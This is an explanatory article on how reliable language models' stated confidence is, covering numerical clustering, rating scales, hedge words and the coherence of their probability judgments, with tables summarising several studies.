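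The variation was similar in size across models and processors, including four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Their tests differed in several ways, including the number of processors per model, so it isn't clear which result is more general. Kim and Kang also found that the token scores of identical answers to identical prompts differed by up to 0.010 when the system processed them in batches. The scores didn't differ in the model that they ran on one input at a time.

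Rounding error alone therefore probably can't explain an 8-point gap between two single-token probabilities, but it might explain a gap of 2 or 3 points. Rounding error is a greater risk when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point. On 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9 percentage points.

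Calculating with 32-bit numbers reduced the share of diverging responses to 2.2%, but it doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept the share below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size removes the variation on a single device but slows the main calculations by about 20%. People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't choose any of these settings, but they can repeat a query and average the results.

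## What does the difference between a stated 85% and a stated 95% mean?

When a model states 85% for one answer and 95% for another of the same kind, the second is usually more likely to be right. But the ten-point gap is a poor measure of how much more likely. Models use only a few different percentages, and they give the same one for a large share of their answers.

### A few favourite numbers

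Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100% and was mostly a multiple of five, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked six models, run at temperature zero, to answer questions and then rate their confidence with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

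| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers with it | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of all answers | Share with the top three numbers | Distinct numbers used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
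| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

Each model used just three numbers for 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers, and none used more than 28 of the 101 available. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. That is barely above its accuracy on all the questions, so its "absolute certainty" was close to a default reply. Accuracy on questions given the other frequently used numbers was also only a few points above the model's average.

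Accuracy at the same stated probability also varied between benchmarks. When GPT-5.2 stated 95%, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA.

The AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 suggest that, despite the clustering, right answers still tend to get higher stated confidence than wrong ones. For the two models that favour 100, however, the reported AUROCs are too high to be consistent with the study's other figures. Since 100 is the top of the scale, all answers given 100 tie for first place. If ties count as half, the accuracies published for each dataset imply an average AUROC of at most about 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.69 for Qwen3-30B. The AUROCs for the other four models are possible, and Meyer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also found that stated confidence ranks answers fairly well.

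To explain the clustering, Dai and Wang examined the token probabilities of two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. On MMLU, multiples of five received 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability at the point where the models write their confidence. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers appear in training text. The token probabilities are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. A model at temperature zero writes its most probable token, so numbers that appear often in its answers must have high probabilities, whatever the reason. Random sampling doesn't remove the clustering. At temperature 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's numbers on MMLU were still multiples of five, down from 94.2%. Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning also did little to correct it.

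### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also tried other scales, converting every number to a value between 0 and 1 before comparing them. Their main measure, the M-ratio, comes from psychology and compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does the task. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, and 0 means that it captures none. The table shows the average M-ratio for the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B, and the average ECE for the six alone.

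| Scale | M-ratio | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model had its highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, which also reduced the preference for round numbers. Multiples of five make up about a fifth of the values on both the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, but on MMLU GPT-5.2 chose them 61.3% of the time on the 0–20 scale and 94.2% on the 0–100 scale. In smaller checks on MMLU, the 0–20 scale kept its advantage at higher temperatures and with two other prompts.

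The improvement in calibration is less certain. The ECE in the table uses bins of equal width, and with so few distinct numbers it depends heavily on where the bins begin and end. When Dai and Wang put equal numbers of answers in each bin, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.051 on the 0–100 scale and 0.048 on the 0–20 scale, so the advantage almost disappeared. The M-ratio may also be biased towards some scales, because Dai and Wang split confidence at 0.9 or 0.95 to calculate it, and the 0–5 and 0–10 scales have only one value above 0.9.

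Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found almost no benefit from a shorter scale. They asked Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify texts, such as film reviews, and state their confidence from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9. The stated confidences clustered more on the 0–9 scale, and a measure of how well they identify answers to discard barely changed. The study didn't test a 0–20 scale.

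The models' confidence ratings got worse when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60. They told the models that 60 meant no confidence at all, but the ratings stayed near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and only about 3 points on the 60–100 scale. Its M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and the other five models also did worse. On the 60–100 scale, 95 is seven eighths of the way up, equivalent to 87.5 on the 0–100 scale, so a model that keeps writing 95 out of habit is stating a lower confidence than before.

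Unusual ranges weakened the preference for round numbers but didn't remove it. Models still gave multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time on a scale from 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of answers were clearly outside the range. Even replacing 100 with 97 as the top of the scale lowered every model's M-ratio by 0.02.

Asking for more digits doesn't help. A model can write 0.873 without any information that distinguishes it from 0.87. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked for confidence to three decimal places in six tests, and ranking cases by score became less accurate in all six. In the worst reported result, a standard measure of ranking fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

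### Ties and jumps

Because of clustering, many comparisons end in a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro would give the same number for two random questions from Dai and Wang's tests about half the time. Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers clustered least, would do so more than a fifth of the time. Sun and colleagues found similar clustering in nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. In the typical combination of model and question set, the answers had only six distinct levels of confidence, and 58% of the answers shared the most common level. A tie doesn't show that two answers are equally likely to be right, since the model may not use any numbers between the ones it gives most often.

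Ties also limit the choice of cutoff for anyone who wants to accept only the more reliable answers. In an example from Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B classified 872 film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and gave 95 for more than half of the reviews. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of its answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, a user had to discard 39.7%, because there was no possible cutoff between the two.

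These figures also imply that answers with a stated 90% were right about 95% of the time, and those with a stated 95% or 98% about 99% of the time. The stated probabilities were too low here, and an increase of at least five points in them corresponded to an increase of about four points in accuracy. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet or on harder texts, the same increase could correspond to a larger or smaller difference in accuracy.

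A very small change inside the model can also make its stated probability jump from one favourite number to another. In the following invented example, a model assigns probability to only three candidate numbers and writes the most probable one.

| Answer | Probability of "85" | Probability of "95" | Probability of "100" | Number written | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 95 | 94.00 |
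| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 95 | 90.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 85 | 90.25 |

B and C are almost identical, and A differs more from B than C does, even though A and B have the same stated probability and C's is ten points lower. A model can therefore state 85% in one prediction and 95% in another when its tendencies to write the two numbers are almost equally strong.

Rounding alone can also change the gap between two probabilities. If a model internally estimated a 72% chance of rain and a 64% chance of a home win but rounded to the nearest five percentage points, it would write 70% and 65%, shrinking the gap from 8 points to 5. Estimates of 72.4% and 72.6%, which are practically equal, would become 70% and 75%.

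Two stated numbers must also refer to the same kind of claim to be comparable. Sun and colleagues point out that a model that answers "No" with 95% confidence is giving "Yes" a probability of 5%. If a model answers "No, 85%" about rain and "Yes, 55%" about a home win, it is giving rain a probability of 15%, so the home win is the likelier event. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers to rate and found that the stated confidence also depended on which accepted form of a correct answer the researchers supplied, and that it barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

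### Confidence in scores for texts

Models' stated confidence also clusters when they measure something that has no simple right answer. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models to score the parts of 1,946 earnings calls in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Each model scored every text on 13 measures, such as optimism, clarity and climate risk, and stated its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. The stated confidence was exactly 0.80 for about 30% of the scores and between 0.70 and 0.95 for more than 80%.

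Pairs of models agreed less when both were more confident, the opposite of what we would expect if higher confidence marked more dependable scores. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 over all texts, 0.48 when both models were at or above their own median confidence, and 0.33 when both were in the top quarter of their own confidence ratings.

Part of this fall may come from the selection. The models were most confident about climate risk when they scored it zero, so the selected scores had almost no differences to correlate, and only six of the 13 measures varied enough for the strictest test. A fixed confidence cut-off of 0.8 kept all 13 measures and gave a correlation of 0.46, so selecting confident scores still didn't improve agreement. A model's confidence was also almost unrelated to how far its score was from the seven models' average (a correlation of −0.08).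 The models were small and inexpensive, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and models can agree without being accurate. But these results give no reason to trust a text score with a confidence of 0.90 more than one with 0.80.

### Using the probabilities behind the number

The weighted averages in the example with A, B and C use information that is missing from the written number. To compute one, a user needs the model's probability for each candidate number. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes the calculation for the numbers 0 to 100. It applies the softmax formula to the logits of those 101 tokens alone, multiplies each number by its resulting probability, and adds the results.

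Many models write a number one digit at a time. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore average the tens digit and the units digit separately:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-32B on four datasets: two of film reviews, one of questions to sort by topic, and one of products to match with searches. The table shows averages over the four datasets. Its last column is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user discards more and more of the least confident ones.

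| Score | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy while discarding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 |
| Weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 |
| Average of four written numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 |

Weighting raised the number of distinct values from 8–12 to 630–2,227, depending on the texts. On the 872 film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But the ranking of right and wrong answers improved only slightly, and calibration hardly at all. Most of the new values separate answers that were previously tied, and those small differences give little information about which answer is right. Fan and colleagues saw a much larger gain in AUROC from the same kind of averaging in mathematics, so the benefit varies a lot between models and tasks.

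The digit formula is also an approximation, because the software reports probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model actually wrote. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 85 and 90, so the correct average is 87.5. The tens digits contribute 85 on average. If the model wrote 90, the units digit adds 0 and the score is 85. If it wrote 85, the units digit adds 5 and the score is 90. An error of 2.5 points matters little when two scores differ by 20, but it could reverse a small difference. The formula also has no term for 100, the number that two of the models Dai and Wang tested gave most often.

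Users who can't see token probabilities can ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and average the stated numbers, as in the last row of the table. This worked about as well as weighting but took four replies instead of one.

### Words instead of numbers

Models often give a word such as "likely" or "possible" instead of a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they attach to 11 such words and compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

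Models gave the other words higher probabilities than people did, so a reader who sees "unlikely" will tend to imagine a lower probability than the model would give for that word. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models' numbers also varied most for this word. People interpret it differently too, with some taking it to mean a probability near zero and others one near 50%.

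The probabilities assigned to opposite words don't add up to 100% either. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" totalled about 96% among the models and 85% among people. If a forecast says that rain is unlikely, you can't use the average for "likely" as the probability of a dry day.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models can convert a probability into words and back. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or phrase that describes it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stands for. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, at 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error a model would have if it always answered 50. Even the best models' errors are large enough that translating 72% and 64% into words could hide or reverse the gap between them.

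The probability a model assigns to a word when asked may differ from how often its answers with that word are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the latter in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled a table of the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions, then used it to score the expressions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave with their answers. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues therefore propose fitting the value of each expression to the model's own record. If a model's answers with "probably" are right 90% of the time, "probably" gets a value near 0.9 for that model, whatever people mean by it. Rare expressions appear in too few answers to be fitted separately, so their values are estimated partly from similar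 expressions.

A fitted value is useful in a new subject only if the model uses the word the same way there. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For every sentence containing an expression such as "I think", they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares to get the confidence that goes with each expression.

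They then used the averages to predict the confidence of new sentences. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. But within any one set of questions, different expressions had much the same average confidence. In 12 of the 13 models, confidence varied more between sets for the same expression than between expressions within the same set. The subject of the question can therefore matter more than the word. If a model calls rain "likely" and a home win "possible", that is weak evidence that it is more confident about the rain.

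The order of the expressions was fairly stable when sentences with no hedge counted as one of them. In most models, the rank correlation between two sets of questions was then about 0.7 or higher. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B. In these two models, whether the model hedged was a more dependable signal than which hedge it used.

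## Do a model's answers to related questions fit together?

A model's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. These rules link the answers to related questions, so someone who asks several such questions can find some errors without waiting to see what happens.

### Four rules and a bettor

The table shows four of the rules, with answers about Saturday that obey them.

| Rule | Coherent answers |
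|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | Rain 0.72, no rain 0.28 |
| Options that exclude each other sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if one of them must happen | Home win 0.64, draw 0.21, away win 0.15 |
| Two events together are no likelier than either one alone | Rain and a home win 0.41 |
| A total equals the sum of its cases, each weighted by its probability | Home win: 0.72 × 0.57 + 0.28 × 0.82 = 0.64 |

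In the last row, 0.57 is the probability of a home win if it rains, and 0.82 is the probability if it stays dry. The two original forecasts, 0.72 for rain and 0.64 for a home win, can't break any of these rules on their own, because neither event implies or excludes the other. The same would be true of 0.05 and 0.99, so we can only find a contradiction by asking the model further questions.

The classic argument for obeying the rules of probability is that a forecaster who breaks them can be made to lose money on bets. Suppose a forecaster has to buy or sell tickets that pay €1 if an event happens, at a price equal to its own probability for the event. If it gives rain 0.72 and a dry day 0.40, a bettor can sell it both tickets for €1.12. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the bettor gains €0.12 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to 0.90, the bettor would buy both tickets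 and gain €0.10. Selling every ticket also guarantees a gain for any set of mutually exclusive options whose probabilities add up to more than 1.

A forecaster breaks the third rule if it gives "a home win" a probability of 0.64 but "rain and a home win" 0.70. The bettor then sells it a ticket on both events for €0.70, buys a ticket on a home win from it for €0.64, and keeps the €0.06 difference. The bettor can't lose that money, because the ticket on a home win pays out whenever the ticket on both events does.

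The fourth rule needs conditional tickets. A ticket on "a home win if it rains" pays €1 for a home win in the rain and nothing for any other result in the rain, and the buyer gets the price back if the day is dry. Suppose the forecaster gives the probabilities in the table, except that it gives a home win 0.70 instead of 0.64. The bettor makes four bets:

| Bet | At the start | If it rains | If it stays dry |
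|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on a home win | +0.70 | −1 for a home win | −1 for a home win |
| Buy a ticket on a home win if it rains | −0.57 | +1 for a home win | +0.57 |
| Buy a ticket on a home win if it stays dry | −0.82 | +0.82 | +1 for a home win |
| Sell a quarter of a ticket on rain | +0.18 | −0.25 | 0 |
| All four together | −0.51 | +0.57 | +0.57 |

The bettor pays €0.51 and gets back €0.57, whatever happens to the weather and the match. The profit of €0.06 equals the gap between 0.70 and 0.64.

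A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them all. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) recount in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A model's probabilities should be coherent even across separate queries, because the loss is just as certain when the bettor places the bets in different conversations, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing a model in one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles.

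### The first tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as "rainy" and "cold" for a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both together, of at least one, and of one without the other. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

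The models' errors followed a pattern also found in studies of people. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs were near zero, and sums with more plus signs were above zero. The larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a pull towards 0.5 could produce this pattern. Suppose a model turns every probability p into 0.8p + 0.1. If A has a probability of 0.50, "B without A" 0.20 and "A or B" 0.70, the model gives 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.76. The same model would give an event and its opposite 0.66 and 0.34 instead of 0.70 and 0.30. These still sum to 1, so a test that checks only whether an event and its opposite sum to 1 would miss the bias.

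Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the tests to ten rules and turned the bettor's profit into a measure. Their bettor trades against an automated market whose prices start at the model's probabilities and move with each trade. If the model gives an event the probability p and its opposite q, the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee is

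V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

V is about 0.01 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60 and about 0.06 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.10. A gap of the same size counts for more near 0 and 1, as it does in log-odds. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, often failed consistency checks. On questions from prediction markets, it failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, 24% of those on conjunctions, and 47% of those on a total and its cases. It also failed 56% of the checks on rewordings of the same question. Much of the incoherence may therefore have come from unstable answers rather than bad logic.

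More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the overall profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The single check that correlated best with the Brier score was whether P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B), at 0.92 and 0.71. The check on an event and its opposite was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. There were few forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because better models do better at both tasks.

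### Asking separately or together

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on 100 cases from the stock market. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 possible events the next day, each in a new session. They measured incoherence as the profit that a bettor can guarantee per euro staked. This is also the smallest number such that the answers can be made coherent without moving any probability by more than that number. If a model gives rain 0.72 and a dry day 0.40, the measure is 0.06, because lowering both by 0.06 makes them sum to 1.

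The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Ranking the models by this average or by Brier score gave largely the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In further tests with GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence. Averaging five repeats reduced it only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Adding irrelevant remarks increased it, in the worst cases about tenfold. Even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the answers significantly less coherent.

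*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the probabilities that a model gave to the different outcomes of a single event, such as each team's chance of winning a title. It found excellent coherence in most of the models it tested, perhaps because asking about related outcomes together makes the answers more consistent.

Incoherence can be much larger when a model researches each question separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it questions about future events, along with the negation of each question. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was typically off by about 28 percentage points on questions from prediction markets and by about 13 on questions from sources such as economic databases. These are root-mean-square figures, so a few very large misses may account for much of them. But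 for many of these questions, negating the question probably changed the forecast by more than the 8-point difference between the probabilities of rain and a home win.

### Exclusive answers that add up to 300%

Stated confidence and P(True) can break the second rule badly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models exam questions with four options, one of them right. They asked for the model's confidence in each option, one at a time, so the four answers should add up to 100%. They put the option either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as if the model had chosen it.

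They measured confidence with P(True), percentages, and phrases such as "very high" converted into numbers. Averaged over the models, the totals for the three measures ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the answer was the user's, and from 198% to 315% when it was the model's own. A total of 315% means an average of 79% per option, although only one of the four options is right.

The models were therefore overconfident in both versions, and more so about answers that seemed to be theirs. The difference averaged 16 points per option with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. This bias alone could account for an 8-point gap between a model's confidence in its own answer to one question and its confidence in a user's answer to another. Presenting both answers as the user's would make the comparison fairer.

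The sum of a model's probabilities for a statement and its opposite also depends on whether one uses its token probabilities or the probabilities it states. In *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether one of three labels applied to a text, and separately whether it did not. The token probabilities of "yes" to the two questions added up to only 0.74 on average, while the model's stated probabilities added up to 1.05. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both questions, which amounts to rejecting both a statement and its opposite.

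Li, He and Li also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. Each label's probability was about 0.05 too high, and the total for the three labels includes that excess three times. When Jev had to choose among all three labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 1.

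### Testing a total against its cases

Some proposed AI systems would rely on the fourth rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design for a system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Its Predictor could answer a question directly, or it could consider several possible explanations, estimate how likely each one is and how likely the answer would be if that explanation were true, and combine the results. Bengio and colleagues expect that direct answers may be incoherent, and they want training to remove any incoherence.

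In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether today's models reach the same answer by both routes without that training. One of his items asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Two sources report that it won't and one reports that it will. Every source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct. The model has to use each source's past reports to judge which kind it is.

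The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. One of the sources that deny it is the Vigoum Gazette, which is careful with a probability of 0.258 and careless with 0.742. If the Gazette is careful, the plant closes with a probability of 0.114. If it is careless, its denial counts for less and the probability is 0.374. The cases add up to the total:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

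Potash asked for each of these five probabilities in a separate call, so the model never saw its other answers. The combined figure, D, is the weighted sum of the model's own answers about the cases. The residual, r, is the difference between the direct answer and D in log-odds:

r = ln[P/(1 − P)] − ln[D/(1 − D)]

If a model got all four case probabilities right but directly answered 0.40, the residual would be −0.41 − (−0.81) = 0.41 (computed before rounding). The residual would be zero if the model directly answered 0.307 instead, or if all five answers were wrong but consistent with one another.

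The main comparison uses 90 items that all seven models answered. Some are about sources, as here, and others are about which of three faults a machine has. The largest group has claims with several parts that must all be true. Some items state every number, while others use words such as "usually". Potash used invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory.

#### Noise or lasting incoherence

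A model can have a large residual because its answers change with the wording, or because its judgments contradict each other regardless of the wording. Potash separated these causes by asking some of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". He assumed that each residual is the sum of a part that stays the same for an item across wordings and noise that changes with the wording.

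The variance of an item's three residuals, averaged over all items, estimates the noise variance σ². Averaging the three residuals of an item removes most of the noise, but a third of its variance remains. Potash therefore subtracts that third:

(persistent residual)² = average of (an item's mean residual)² − σ²/3

Potash sets the result to zero if it is negative. Suppose one model had residuals of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 on every item. Their mean is zero, so the persistent residual would be zero and the noise 0.4. If a second model had residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every item, the noise would be 0.1 and the persistent residual about 0.4. Averaging enough answers would make the first model coherent, but not the second. Because Potash asked each wording only once, the noise also includes any random variation between identical queries.

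The table shows the results in log-odds, except for the second column of figures. The last column is the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

| Model | Average residual | In percentage points | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
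| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

The best two models were coherent to within about 2 points on average. Gemini's and GLM's residuals were the same size on average, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would help. Gemini's varied just as much, but around values away from zero.

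Most of the persistent error differed from item to item, so shifting all of a model's answers by a fixed amount could not remove it. Scientist AI, or any other system that combines such answers, would inherit these errors, and more sampling would not remove them.

The models made almost no errors when the source and machine items stated every number. The largest residuals came from claims with several parts and verbal descriptions, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On claims with several parts, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its combined figures, while Gemini's tended to be lower, so the models don't share the same bias.

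Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent either. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Gemini, GLM and Grok used 4,400 to 7,200. Models also differ in many other ways, but within each model, a wording that led to longer reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers than another wording of the same question.

#### What a large residual reveals

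Five more items show how a residual can expose a mistake. In one, technicians chose a slow or a fast charge for each of 300 batteries from two production lines. The question asked for the probability that a random battery would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that technicians did charge slowly, but most of those came from the better production line. DeepSeek also answered correctly for each line, and combining those two answers gives the correct probability, 0.605.

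In all seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. However, GPT had only two cases with residuals above 0.5, and Opus had only four.

Part of this link is mechanical, because the residual can't exceed the error of the direct answer plus the error of the combined figure. If these two figures are 0.5 apart in log-odds, at least one of them must be at least 0.25 from the truth. This holds for any model, so it isn't evidence about how a model reasons. A large residual also doesn't show which figure is less accurate. When the residual was above 0.5, the combined figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

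Ninety items are enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not models that are adjacent in the table. The estimates of noise and persistence come from just 57 items, and the interval for Opus includes GPT's figure. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. All the items were about short, artificial records, so the figures may not apply to forecasts of real events.

### What coherence proves

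Incoherent answers can't all be right, but the rules of probability don't determine which one to change. In an example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so at least one number is wrong. The nearest coherent answers are 45% for both. Changing to these improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

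Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate. In the election example, the change to 45% lowers the sum of the two squared errors whatever happens, but often by very little. The sum falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the candidate doesn't win by 1%, from 0.61 to 0.505 if the margin is between 1% and 5%, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the margin is larger. The guarantee applies to the two forecasts together, so a user who cares about only one may end up with a worse forecast.

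Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions with its forecasts on related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more coherent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably under other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues compared several ways to repair GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every contradiction, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The best method was a model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82 to 90% of the incoherence. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the evidence behind the forecasts rather than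 in the contradictions between them.

Coherent answers can all be wrong. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails obeys the rules of probability, but both numbers are wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some checks by answering 50% to every question. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and its overall probability for an event equals the weighted average of its probabilities for that event in each case. It fails only on questions about three or more mutually exclusive options, or about certain combinations of events.

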